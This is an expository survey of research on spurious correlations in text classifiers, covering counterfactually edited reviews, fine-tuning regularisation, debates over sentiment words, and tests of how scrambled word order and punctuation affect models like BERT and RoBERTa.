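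Sarcasm can make a review negative without removing its positive words. One rewritten review in a later dataset turns praise for a "deep" and "realistic" view into mockery by putting both words in quotation marks and adding "who are they kidding?" Some negative sentences, such as "How could anyone sit through this movie?", contain no negative words.

In all these cases, the classifier gives weight to words that do express sentiment but misses how the context changes their meaning. Giving weight to words that correlate with a label without expressing any sentiment is a different fault.

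### Bystanders

Many of the words that classifiers weight most heavily correlate with sentiment without causing it. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Limitations of Exploiting Causal Effects to Resolve Linguistic Spurious Correlations*, used two sets of reviews for which earlier researchers had trained a word-based model and judged its most heavily weighted words by hand. Of 366 such words for film reviews, the earlier researchers judged 174 to be genuine causes of the sentiment and 90 to be spurious, and left the rest unjudged. For reviews of Kindle books, they judged 100 words genuine and 119 spurious. Even a word like "and" can be spuriously correlated with sentiment, and in IMDB film reviews it correlates more strongly with positive sentiment than "excellent" does.

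Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, found the same pattern in a word-based classifier trained on IMDB. It gave high positive weights to "romantic", "lives" and "my", and high negative weights to "horror", "script" and "minutes". If IMDB users tend to give horror films bad reviews, "horror" will predict a negative label. But a classifier that learned this would misjudge good horror films and be less accurate on a website for horror fans.

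### Reviews edited to reverse their sentiment

Kaushik and his co-authors tried to break these correlations by having people rewrite reviews. They drew 2,500 reviews, half positive and half negative, from the shorter 80% of the IMDB training set. They asked two crowdworkers to reverse each review's sentiment while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Workers spent about five minutes on each revision and earned $0.65 for it. The researchers rejected about 2% of the revisions and chose one at random for each review, which left 1,707 pairs for training and 488 for testing.

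Besides swapping adjectives, workers added sarcasm, put "predictable" in front of a noun, or changed a rating from 3 stars out of 10 to 8. One changed "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic". The edits didn't change a film's genre, so "horror" now appeared equally often in positive and negative reviews, and the word didn't help a classifier trained on both versions tell them apart.

The table shows accuracy in percent on original and edited test reviews, for a support vector machine that sees only words and for BERT.

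| Training reviews | Word-based, original | Word-based, edited | BERT, original | BERT, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 1,700 original and 1,700 edited | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 19,000 original | 87.8 | 60.9 | 93.2 | 88.3 |
| 19,000 original and 1,700 edited | 87.8 | 76.2 | 93.2 | 93.9 |

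The word-based model trained on original reviews did no better than guessing on edited ones. BERT's accuracy fell by only about 5 points, perhaps because its pretraining had exposed it to text where the spurious correlations did not hold. Training on both versions raised both models' accuracy on edited reviews above 87%. On original reviews, they scored less than 2 points below models trained on the same number of reviews, all original. With 488 test reviews, chance alone could produce a difference that small.

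Bystanders can't explain all of the word-based model's collapse. The researchers also trained models on original reviews after cutting every passage that a worker had changed, which left mostly bystanders. Three of the older models still scored 58% to 60% on complete reviews, and BERT scored 49%, so bystanders carry a real but weak signal. Much of the collapse probably comes from the edits themselves, because a model that only counts words cannot detect that "supposed to be fantastic" is a complaint.

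The edited reviews also seem easier to classify by keyword. A word-based model reached 91.2% accuracy when trained and tested on edited reviews, compared with 80.0% when trained and tested on original reviews. Workers who made a review positive often inserted "great", "good", "best" and "amazing", which probably gave the edited reviews a more uniform vocabulary than real ones. BERT distinguished edited reviews from original ones with 77% accuracy. High accuracy on edited reviews is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than it appears.

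Text from other sources is a fairer test, since no one edited it. Training BERT on the mixed set instead of 3,400 original reviews raised its accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts, and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. Most of the older models improved too, some by more than 10 percentage points.

### Why edited data helps less than hoped

Later work found that the benefit depends on what the editors change. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain this with a sentence pair from SNLI. The premise describes a lady with two children who are eating pizza. An editor turns the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". In the resulting pair, "two" appears once with each label, so a model could learn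 to ignore numbers and would then miss the contradiction when someone changes "two" to "three".

To test this, they trained RoBERTa on 700 SNLI examples and 700 edited versions of them, using one type of edit at a time. A model trained on insertions got 79.3% right on other insertions, but only 67.8% on examples where the editor had replaced a word and 55.0% on examples that involved negation. A model trained on the same number of ordinary SNLI examples got 75.2% and 69.3% on those last two groups. Using more types of edit without adding examples improved accuracy on MNLI, which supports their explanation.

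The benefit also shrank as models and datasets grew. Edited SNLI data improved accuracy on MNLI only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples. The full set of edited data lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI from 73.8% to 70.0% and made almost no difference for BERT. The edits strengthened the known link between negation and the contradiction label, because workers often inserted a negation when they needed a contradiction.

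Joshi and He studied inference and question answering, so their results don't transfer automatically to reviews, but there is some reason to expect the same problem. When two workers edited the same review, the positions they changed overlapped by only 25.5% on average, and by 16.2% in the longest reviews. Each worker therefore left in place many words that the other changed. If "enjoyable" remains in a review that is now negative, the training data makes the word look irrelevant to sentiment. The gains on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp were real, but they came from training sets of 3,400 reviews, and the edited data might help less with a larger set.

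One response is to allow looser edits. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to write new reviews that resembled the originals but could differ from them much more than a minimal edit would. Adding these reviews to the training data improved sentiment classification on both familiar and unfamiliar sources, and in some settings they outperformed hand-edited reviews. These results fit the idea that variety matters more than keeping the edit small.

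### How fine-tuning moves words together

Another approach restricts how far fine-tuning can change the model, rather than editing the training data. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) starts with the example of a classifier trained on "The performances were excellent" and "strong and exquisite performances", which then labels "lackluster performances" as positive. The study examines the model's internals to find out how a neutral word like "performances" acquires such influence.

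A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, and tokens with similar meanings usually get similar lists. The study filtered 50,000 Amazon reviews so that "book" went with positive reviews and "movie" with negative ones, fine-tuned RoBERTa on them, and listed each word's nearest neighbours before and after. Fine-tuning made the model represent "movie" much like words of complaint. The word's neighbours had included "film", "music" and "picture", but now included "disappointing", "flawed" and "wasted". The neighbours of "book" now included "perfect" and "remarkable".

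The same thing happened without any filtering in SST-2, a standard set of single sentences from film reviews. "Spielberg" occurs mostly in positive examples there, and its neighbours changed from similar-looking names such as "rosenberg" and "goldberg" to "exquisite", "important" and "remarkable".

The proposed remedy is NFL, which stands for "doN't Forget your Language". It keeps the fine-tuned model close to the pretrained one, which has never seen the task's labels and so cannot have learned that "movie" predicts a bad review. There are four versions:

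- NFL-F freezes the language model and trains only the output layer.
- NFL-PT also freezes the language model, but trains some additional input vectors that steer it.
- NFL-CP lets all the weights change, with a penalty that grows as they move away from their original values.
- NFL-CO penalises changes in the representations of the tokens.

For NFL-CO, let h_i be the representation of token i during fine-tuning and h_i⁰ its representation in the original model. The training loss becomes

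loss = classification loss + λ × sum over tokens of [1 − cos(h_i, h_i⁰)]

The cosine is 1 when the two representations point in the same direction, so an unchanged token adds no penalty. λ sets the strength of the penalty for a change. A token's representation can still change if this improves classification enough, but the gain from a weak correlation may no longer outweigh the penalty.

The table gives percent accuracy on test reviews with the same bias as the training data and on reviews that contain "book" or "movie" but come from data without the bias.

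| Training method | Biased reviews | Unbiased reviews with "book" or "movie" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.7 | 53.3 |
| NFL-F | 89.5 | 77.3 |
| NFL-CO | 92.9 | 85.7 |
| NFL-CP | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| NFL-PT | 94.2 | 92.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on unbiased data | 94.8 | 95.6 |

Ordinary fine-tuning scored 95.7% on data with the bias and little better than guessing on data without it. NFL-CP and NFL-PT recovered most of the loss without information about which words were spurious. Retraining only the biased model's output layer on unbiased data reached at most 88.9%, less than either method, which suggests that the bias had damaged the model's representations as well as its output layer.

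NFL restrains neutral words and sentiment words alike. This does little harm here because the pretrained model already places "excellent" near "perfect". It would do more harm on a task where ordinary words carry unusual meanings that the model has to learn. The bias in this experiment was also much stronger than most natural biases, so the gain on ordinary reviews would probably be smaller than the roughly 40 points seen here.

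A large language model that labels reviews from a written instruction is not fine-tuned on labelled reviews, so this mechanism cannot affect it. It may still have learned associations between directors and praise during pretraining, and fine-tuning it on reviews would bring back the risk.

### Should "amazing" count as evidence?

Researchers agree that "spielberg" is not evidence of sentiment, but they disagree about how to treat "amazing". Gardner and colleagues hold that in a test of language understanding, even "amazing" should carry no information about the label by itself. They accept that the word is more common in positive reviews and that a company sorting reviews would be right to use it, but they attribute this correlation to how often people use the word sincerely. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can be negated, sarcastic or metaphorical, and judges the whole sentence.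 If a model can succeed on a dataset by spotting "amazing", its success doesn't show that it can read this way.

Pang's classifier labeled 82.9% of reviews correctly with no information about word order except negation tags, which made almost no difference. A score in the eighties on ordinary reviews is therefore not evidence that a model can handle phrases like "not amazing".

Eisenstein objects that no realistic dataset could meet this standard, even if nobody involved in making it was biased. His argument uses a small artificial language in which every sentence has a subject, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective. A positive sentence says either "was great" or "wasn't disappointing", and a negative one either "was disappointing" or "wasn't great". Let b₊ be the share of positive sentences that use the plain form, and b₋ the share of negative sentences that do. If the two labels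 are equally common, then

P(positive | "great") = b₊ / (b₊ + 1 − b₋)

P(negative | "wasn't") = (1 − b₋) / ((1 − b₊) + (1 − b₋))

Suppose people use the plain form in 95% of positive sentences and 80% of negative ones. A sentence containing "great" is then positive 83% of the time, and one containing "wasn't" is negative 80% of the time. These correlations come from the way people ordinarily speak.

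Suppose a researcher rebalances the data so that "great" predicts nothing. This requires b₊ + b₋ = 1, for instance with b₊ still at 95% and b₋ at 5%. Nearly all negative sentences now say "wasn't great", and "wasn't" is negative 95% of the time, so removing the correlation between "great" and sentiment has strengthened the one for "wasn't". Both correlations disappear only if b₊ and b₋ are 1/2, so that people say "wasn't disappointing" as often as "was great". In a real language, the researcher would have to balance thousands of such words at once.

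Even in the perfectly balanced dataset, replacing "great" with "disappointing" reverses the sentiment of a sentence, so a word can help determine the label without correlating with it. Eisenstein concludes that researchers should concentrate on words like "pizza", which correlate with the label even though editing them doesn't change it. These correlations are also the least likely to hold elsewhere, since other reviewers might dislike pizza but would probably still use "amazing" as praise.

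Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, likewise doubt that balancing can succeed, and question the practice of building ever larger training sets. They point out that phrases can predict the label just as single words can, so there is no principled reason to balance only single words. But if a phrase like "waste of time" must also be uninformative, it is unclear at what length to stop balancing. A phrase as long as the review has to predict the label, or the task would be impossible.

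*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* offers a more precise vocabulary, based on two questions about a word and a label:

- Necessity: if a text contains the word and has the label, how likely is the label to change when another fitting word takes its place?
- Sufficiency: if a text has neither the word nor the label, how likely is adding the word to produce the label?

A director's name scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, so a classifier should ignore it. "Not" scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency, so a classifier must use it, but only with its context. A sentence like "the movie is brilliant" comes closest to being sufficient. The scores are averages, so individual texts can differ. For example, the film title determines the sentiment in "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic".

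The paper defines a feature's spuriousness as 1 minus its sufficiency. By this measure, nearly every word is somewhat spurious, because context can nearly always override it. The paper agrees with Gardner and his co-authors on this point but not on the remedy, because erasing a necessary feature from a model's representations considerably reduced the model's accuracy.

The two positions mostly concern different goals. Eisenstein has the better case when the goal is to train a classifier for real reviews, because "amazing" has a stable meaning and discarding it wastes evidence. But a test set in which "amazing" appears equally often in positive and negative examples is more informative than ordinary reviews for checking whether a model reads whole sentences. Eisenstein grants that a model that depends on negation being rare has not mastered the task.

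### UNMASK's null result on sentiment words

Ravuru and Srivastava ran UNMASK, the automatic search that found BERT using nine of ten cues on MNLI, on SST-2 and IMDB. It proposed ten lists of words or phrases for each dataset, such as "superb", "excellent" and "wonderful" for positive reviews. The odds of the associated label were on average about five times as high when a review matched a list. Five lists on SST-2 and eight on IMDB had enough examples to test. Removing the listed words changed BERT's probability for the label by an average of 0.26 percentage points on SST-2 and 0.67 on IMDB, far below the 3-point threshold for counting a list as exploited. By this measure, BERT exploited none of the tested lists, but that may not settle whether models rely on words like "amazing".

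The conclusion in the paper's appendix, that the model has learned to ignore these correlations, doesn't follow from this result. Every edit had to preserve the review's sentiment, and could do so by replacing "superb" with another positive word. The test therefore excludes edits that let the label change, which are the ones that would show whether a sentiment word is necessary.

Other results in the same paper suggest that BERT does use these words. When the researchers erased the directions in BERT's internal representations that corresponded to the eight IMDB lists, its accuracy fell from 92.1% to 72.2%. This probably removed much other information about sentiment too, but it would be odd if the model had been ignoring the words. The eight lists had also passed an earlier screen, which checks whether the model mislabels reviews more often when they contain words associated with the opposite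 label. For example, BERT was more likely to call a negative review positive if it contained words like "superb". Such reviews are often mixed, so the rest of the text may be partly responsible.

The null result supports the narrower conclusion that BERT's predictions did not depend on a reviewer choosing "superb" over a synonym, which is how a good sentiment classifier should behave. The experiment used one model and one training run, and left half of the SST-2 lists untested. All the lists contained words or phrases that express an opinion, so the result does not apply to words such as "spielberg" or "performances". To find out whether "amazing" has too much influence on predictions, researchers would have to insert it into negative reviews without changing their overall sentiment.

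### Words that are necessary or sufficient

The effect of a single word is hard to measure in a long review, even when an edit may change the label. Cheng and colleagues estimated how much the presence of a positive word raises the probability of a positive label in Kindle reviews. The average effect was 0.547 when the rest of the text had equal numbers of positive and negative words, but 0.239 when it had three more positive words than negative ones. As in the deletion tests, the remaining positive words make up for the missing one. A method that discards words with small effects could therefore discard "excellent" as irrelevant.

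They propose to estimate necessity and sufficiency separately. Let p₁ be the probability of a positive label with the word present and p₀ the probability with it absent, given the same surrounding text. If the word never makes a text more negative, their formulas simplify to

necessity = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁

sufficiency = (p₁ − p₀)/(1 − p₀)

Suppose that adding "excellent" to a neutral sentence raises the probability of a positive label from 0.5 to 0.95. The effect is 0.45, the necessity 0.47 and the sufficiency 0.9. In a sentence that already contains "marvelous", it might raise the probability from 0.9 to 0.99. The effect and necessity are then both only 0.09, but the sufficiency is still 0.9 because it divides the increase by the largest increase possible. Since necessity shrinks along with the plain effect when the probability is already high, most of the improvement should come from sufficiency.

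The method removes the words that score lowest on the two measures and retrains the classifier on the rest. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the same measures to identify genuine words, then applies contrastive training, which teaches a model which texts to represent as similar and which as different. Both methods need a separate estimate for every word, which is unreliable for rare words and impossible for new ones. *Text Embedding as Treatment* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues) instead estimates effects from a word's numerical representation, so what the model learns about "excellent" can also apply to a synonym it has rarely seen.

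The formulas depend on the assumption that a word always pushes the sentiment in the same direction. This is reasonable for "excellent" in most reviews, but it is false for "not", which turns praise into criticism or the reverse, and for "excellent" in "not excellent". The method can therefore help to separate "excellent" from "spielberg", but it cannot teach a classifier to recognize when "excellent" is not a compliment.

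## Shuffled sentences: which tasks need word order

Scrambling the words of a text shows how far a classifier's prediction depends on their order. In an example from *Out of Order* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2020), RoBERTa labels the review "the film's performances are thrilling" positive with full confidence, and does the same for "'s thrilling are the performances film". Scrambling has little effect here because "thrilling" is praise wherever it appears. It should have a much larger effect in natural language inference. The hypothesis "Maria beat Anna at chess" contradicts the premise "Anna beat Maria at chess", but both use the same five words, so nobody could work out the right label from a scrambled hypothesis.

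### Six tasks side by side

Pham and colleagues compared tasks from GLUE, a widely used collection of language-understanding tests. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a compact relative of BERT) on each task, and kept only test examples that the model had labelled correctly, with equal numbers of both labels. They then scrambled one sentence in each example, left its final punctuation in place, and counted how many predictions stayed the same. All models start at 100% because of the selection, and guessing would give 50%. If p is the percentage that stays the same, the sensitivity to word order is

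s = (100 − p)/(100 − 50)

which is 0 if no prediction changes and 1 if the score falls to chance. The table gives the percentage of unchanged predictions, averaged over the three models and ten random scrambles, and the sensitivity when single words are scrambled.

| Task | What the model decides | Single words scrambled | Three-word chunks scrambled | Two nouns swapped | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
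| CoLA | Is the sentence grammatical? | 50.7 | 56.4 | 71.8 | 0.99 |
| RTE | Does the passage entail the sentence? | 75.7 | 85.2 | 85.9 | 0.49 |
| QQP | Do two questions ask the same thing? | 83.2 | 89.0 | 86.9 | 0.34 |
| MRPC | Are two sentences paraphrases? | 83.9 | 89.4 | 96.5 | 0.32 |
| SST-2 | Is the review positive? | 84.0 | 90.6 | 97.8 | 0.32 |
| QNLI | Does the passage answer the question? | 89.4 | 95.3 | 94.3 | 0.21 |

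Only grammatical acceptability (CoLA) fell to chance. This is the correct behaviour, because scrambling makes a grammatical sentence ungrammatical, so half of the predictions should change. BERT-type models can therefore detect word order when the labels require it. On the other five tasks, at least three quarters of the predictions stayed the same.

For sentiment, Pham and colleagues took the SST-2 reviews that RoBERTa labelled correctly in all five shuffled versions and used attribution to find the most important word in each review. When a sentiment dictionary listed that word as positive, the review was always positive, and when it listed the word as negative, the review was negative 94.4% of the time. The researchers estimate that a single word could be enough to classify at least 60% of SST-2 reviews. Their direct evidence covers only about 37% of the test set, because the reviews they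 analysed made up about 65% of it and the dictionary contained only 57% of those reviews' top words.

In QNLI, a model can get many examples right by matching words in the question to words in the passage. RoBERTa accepted a passage about Phillips managing the Apollo programme as an answer to "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?" Researchers found 15 attention heads (components that let one token draw on others) that paired up similar words. Switching them off lowered accuracy from 100% to 75.5%, while switching off 15 random heads lowered it only to 97.0%.

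RTE was the most sensitive of the five, as the chess example would suggest, but larger inference datasets don't show the same difference from sentiment. Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, shuffled texts until no two neighbouring words were together. RoBERTa kept its prediction for 79.4% of MNLI pairs, 81.1% of SNLI pairs and 84.8% of SST-2 reviews. MNLI and SNLI have three labels, so chance is about 33%. Replacing 50 with 33 in the formula gives a sensitivity of 0.31 for MNLI, almost the same as the 0.30 for SST-2. One likely reason is that shuffling preserves the known shortcuts in MNLI, negation and word overlap.

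### Scrambling the premise as well

In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) scrambled both sentences of each MNLI pair 100 times, moving every word from its original position each time. In one pair, the premise is "Boats in daily use lie within feet of the fashionable bars and restaurants" and the hypothesis is "There are boats close to bars and restaurants". RoBERTa still answered "entailment" when the hypothesis read "bars restaurants are There and to close boats" and the premise was also scrambled. Unlike the chess pair, this one has only one sensible reading, because boats being close to bars means the same as bars being close to boats.

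RoBERTa uses word order to some extent on MNLI. For pairs it had labelled correctly in normal order, it also labelled an average of 70.7% of the scrambles correctly, whereas a model that only counted words would score 100%. InferSent, an older network, came closer to counting words, with 84.2%. The paper's most prominent figure is that 98.7% of pairs have at least one scramble that RoBERTa labels correctly. This is much less informative than the average, because a model guessing at random among three labels would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 tries.

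The comparisons with people in these studies are weaker than they look. Sinha and colleagues tested two experts on 200 scrambled pairs selected because RoBERTa got them right, so the model's score was 100% by design. The experts labelled 58% and 38% correctly. Gupta and colleagues found that crowdworkers labelled 35% of damaged inference pairs correctly, compared with 77% of intact ones. Many of the damaged pairs had missing or replaced words, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of word order.

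### What an unchanged prediction can mean

It is tempting to conclude that a model ignores word order if its predictions survive shuffling. But the words alone may be enough to fix the meaning. Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024), in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, trained a language model to put scrambled sentences back in order. It restored 94.8% of sentences like "Sam throws the rock", where only Sam can do the throwing, but 50.6% of sentences like "Sam beats John". They then measured how much a scramble t reveals about the original sentence s:

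pmi(s; t) = log2( q(s | t) / p(s) )

q is the probability that the reordering model gives the original sentence after seeing the scramble, and p is the sentence's probability without the scramble. If the original is "Sam beats John", the scramble fits "John beats Sam" equally well, so even a perfect reordering model has a q of 1/2. The score is then one bit lower than if the order were certain.

RoBERTa's predictions on SST-2 and MRPC stayed almost equally stable whether the original word order was easy or hard to recover. On RTE, they were close to random for the sentences whose order was hardest to recover. The average in the table above therefore probably mixes pairs like the one about boats, where scrambling does no harm, with pairs like the one about chess. The evidence for an effect across tasks is weaker, since the uncertainty interval for its size, −0.09 to 3.67, just includes zero.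 But sentences like "Sam beats John" seem to be the exception in ordinary text. *Grammatical cues to subjecthood are redundant in a majority of simple clauses* (2022) found that in English and Russian, the meanings of the key words are usually enough to tell who did what to whom.

A model may also reconstruct some of the original word order internally. In *UnNatural Language Inference*, RoBERTa and related models did better on shuffled sentences in which words happened to have neighbours of the usual grammatical type, while the older networks did not. This is consistent with partial reconstruction, but it may only mean that those sentences were more like text the models had already seen.

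The third difficulty is that scrambled text is unlike anything in the classifier's fine-tuning data, yet the classifier must still choose a label. "Positive" is the best guess for a jumble that contains "thrilling", even for a model that uses word order in normal sentences. Gupta and colleagues argue that a reliable model should at least have low confidence on such text, but RoBERTa's average confidence on damaged MNLI pairs was 94.6%. This is a good reason to distrust its confidence, but it is not evidence about how the model processes intact sentences.

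Labels may also miss the effects of word order on a model's internal representations. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) compared BERT's representations of original and shuffled text and found a similarity of 0.89 when blocks of eight words were shuffled and 0.72 when single words were. Well-formed sentences that contain the same words but differ in meaning, such as those in HANS, avoid most of these problems because they look normal and have a correct answer.

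### Pretraining on scrambled text

The experiments so far scrambled the test data. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) scrambled every sentence of the 16 gigabytes of text on which they pretrained RoBERTa, then fine-tuned and tested it on text in normal order. They also pretrained a version on normal text without position codes, so it couldn't distinguish one word order from another. In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) tested the same models on harder tasks, including the last two in the table. The figures are accuracy in percent.

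| Task | Normal pretraining | Scrambled pretraining | No position codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 93.8 | 90.4 | 83.2 |
| MNLI (inference) | 86.1 | 82.6 | 63.4 |
| RTE (inference) | 73.6 | 68.5 | 54.8 |
| PAWS (paraphrases with swapped words) | 94.5 | 89.7 | 57.2 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 77.6 | 72.4 | 66.0 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 62.9 | 55.7 | 52.7 |

Pretraining on scrambled sentences lowered the average score on GLUE and PAWS by only 3.3 points. Sinha and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit of pretraining comes from learning which words occur together, and that models can learn the word order they need during fine-tuning. PAWS supports the second point because its sentence pairs have nearly the same words, and the model without position codes did little better than guessing. The model pretrained on scrambled sentences must therefore have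 learned to use word order from the fine-tuning examples.

When the researchers shuffled the fine-tuning sentences too, accuracy on normal test sentences fell clearly on every task except QQP and QNLI, but it could still exceed 80% on MNLI, SST-2 and MRPC. Gupta and colleagues found that a normally pretrained RoBERTa, fine-tuned only on shuffled MNLI, kept about 97% of its usual accuracy. High scores on these datasets are therefore weak evidence that a model uses sentence structure.

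Scrambled pretraining does not remove all information about word order. Ravishankar and colleagues point out that the words were shuffled before they were split into tokens, so the pieces of a rare word stayed together and in order. Some neighbouring words in short sentences also stay together by chance. A simple classifier using the scrambled model's representations could tell which of two words came first in a normal sentence with 65% to 72% accuracy, compared with 80% to 82% for the normal model and about 50% for the model without position codes.

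The loss was also larger on tasks that depend on who did what. In "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", a reader can't tell who "he" is without knowing who did the explaining. On WinoGrande, which consists of such problems, scrambled pretraining removed more than half of the gain over chance (50%). *The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited* (2025) found a similar weakness after pretraining RoBERTa and GPT-2 on altered transcripts of speech to children. Shuffling the words harmed the models' knowledge of verb meanings more than replacing the other content words around the verbs did.

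### Training models to notice scrambled input

Models can easily learn to react to scrambled text. *UnNatural Language Inference* fine-tuned RoBERTa with an extra term that rewarded equal label probabilities on scrambled pairs. The share of MNLI pairs with at least one correctly labelled scramble fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, about what a model would get by giving every scramble the same label. Accuracy on normal pairs stayed at about 91%. Gupta and colleagues instead added a fourth label, "invalid". RoBERTa then recognised 97.1% of damaged MNLI inputs, but its accuracy on normal ones dropped from 87.3% to 85.4%.

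A model could learn to spot scrambled text and still ignore word order in normal sentences. Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023), in *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation*, tested this on HANS after training BERT on MNLI with an "invalid" label for scrambled pairs. On HANS pairs where the hypothesis does not follow from the premise, accuracy rose from 0.6% to 38.1% when the hypothesis was an unbroken stretch of the premise, and from 2.7% to 11.5% when it was a complete phrase from the premise. Learning to reject scrambled text made BERT somewhat less dependent on word overlap, although it still got most of these pairs wrong.

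Pham and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to recognise sentences in which two words had been swapped, then fine-tuned it on the actual task. This made it 1.5 to 2 times as sensitive to scrambling. Average accuracy on normal text rose by one point on RTE (about three of its 277 test pairs) and by less than 0.2 points on QQP, MRPC and QNLI. It fell by 0.3 points on SST-2, where greater sensitivity to order is little use because single words carry most of the evidence.

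### Large language models and scrambled text

Newer models can also cope with scrambled text, and they are better at repairing it. In *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023), Cao, Kojima and colleagues gave GPT-4 sentences with the letters of every word jumbled, such as one that began "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs". GPT-4 removed 95% of the differences from the original sentences, but the words themselves were still in order. *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?* (2024) shuffled the words of the facts that language models needed to answer questions. It found little effect on their answers, and suggested that the models might restore the order before answering.

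Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested longer texts in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*. They had three language models write out their reasoning on difficult problems, scrambled all the words, and made the models answer immediately from the scrambled text. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after scrambling.

| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 78.0 → 77.7 | 55.9 → 0.3 | 58.1 → 48.0 |
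| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.3 → 62.2 | 50.3 → 31.1 | 71.2 → 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.7 → 89.7 | 63.5 → 27.2 | 78.8 → 69.7 |

The task makes a large difference here too. Each mathematics problem has a single whole number as its answer, and that number usually appears somewhere in the reasoning, so a model may be able to find it in the scrambled text. A program needs its parts in the right order. The science questions are closest to classification because they offer four options. Scrambling lowered scores on them by 9 to 16 points, and the models kept between 42% and 71% of the benefit of the reasoning.

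These results don't show whether the models rebuilt the reasoning or found the answer in it. OLMo did almost equally well on scrambled mathematics after pretraining alone, so its tolerance does not come from later training to follow instructions or to reason.

Grammar tests show more directly whether large models notice word order, and the results are mixed. *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (2024) asked models to pick the acceptable sentence from each pair, and they did much worse when both sentences had the same words in a different order. But in *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 correctly judged all the English sentences that tested inversion, the change of order that turns a statement into a question. In Norwegian, it got 78% of the inversion sets entirely right.

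## Punctuation: a misleading cue or a store of sentence meaning

Tests of text classifiers often find that a full stop or comma strongly affects a prediction, even though a comma looks the same in a positive review as in a negative one. The mark may be a spurious cue. If the positive reviews in a training set happened to contain more commas, a classifier could learn to treat commas as a sign of praise. Another explanation is that the model uses the mark to store information about the sentence. As it processes "the plot is thin, but the cast is superb", it can copy the judgement in the first clause into its internal representation of the comma and use it from there. Removing the comma would then change the prediction because it also removes the stored judgement, which is real evidence from the review.

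### Punctuation as a cue

San Joaquin and Skubacz (2022), in *Applying Multilingual Models to Question Answering (QA)*, trained a classifier on top of a Finnish version of BERT with fixed weights to decide whether a passage contains the answer to a question. They identified the most important tokens with integrated gradients, an attribution method that adds up gradients in small steps from a blank input to the real one. Full stops and commas were among the tokens that pushed predictions most strongly towards "answerable", while question marks and dashes pushed them towards "unanswerable".

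They then took passages that the classifier had correctly called answerable and replaced every full stop with a question mark and every comma with a dash. The classifier's confidence fell for many passages, and for some it fell below 50%, which changed the prediction.

This fits the cue explanation, and such a cue could easily arise because a longer passage has more full stops and more room for an answer. But the evidence is limited. San Joaquin and Skubacz computed attributions for only five examples of each label. They also changed all the full stops and commas in a passage at once, which turned statements into questions, and did not compare the effect with that of replacing other common tokens.

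In *On Sensitivity of Deep Learning Based Text Classification Algorithms*, Miyajiwala, Ladkat and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on raw text and tested them on cleaned text, and the reverse. Cleaning removed punctuation, lowercased every word and spelled out contractions like "can't", so the results don't isolate the effect of punctuation. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent.

| Task | Trained and tested on raw text | Trained on raw, tested on cleaned | Trained and tested on cleaned text | Trained on cleaned, tested on raw |
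|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 91.1 | 90.0 | 90.6 | 90.7 |
| TweetEval (sentiment of tweets) | 68.3 | 67.1 | 67.2 | 67.4 |
| BBC News (topic) | 98.0 | 95.0 | 97.7 | 98.4 |
| TREC-6 (type of question) | 97.2 | 93.0 | 96.2 | 86.4 |

Models trained and tested on cleaned text did about as well as those trained and tested on raw text, so these tasks hardly need punctuation. Yet models trained on raw text lost between 1 and 4 points when tested without punctuation, perhaps because they had learned to use it as a cue. But the last column suggests that unfamiliar punctuation or capital letters can lower a classifier's accuracy without being cues. The model fine-tuned on cleaned questions lost almost 10 points on raw questions, even though it had seen no punctuation in fine-tuning and so could not have learned to link a mark with a label.

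The clearest evidence of over-reliance comes from parsers, programs that work out a sentence's grammar by linking each word to the word it depends on. *Nightmare at test time* (Søgaard, de Lhoneux and Augenstein, 2018) tested five English parsers on newspaper text and measured the share of words given both the right link and the right grammatical label. When full stops and commas were removed, the best parser's score fell from 91.8% to 86.9%, a 60% increase in errors. It fell to 79.4% when each word instead had a 10% chance of an added comma and a 10% chance of an added full stop.

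The researchers also trained a version of the best parser that ignored full stops and commas. It scored 89.8% no matter how they altered the punctuation. On the original text, it scored 2 points lower than the ordinary version, probably because commas often mark where a clause ends, which makes them legitimate evidence about grammar.

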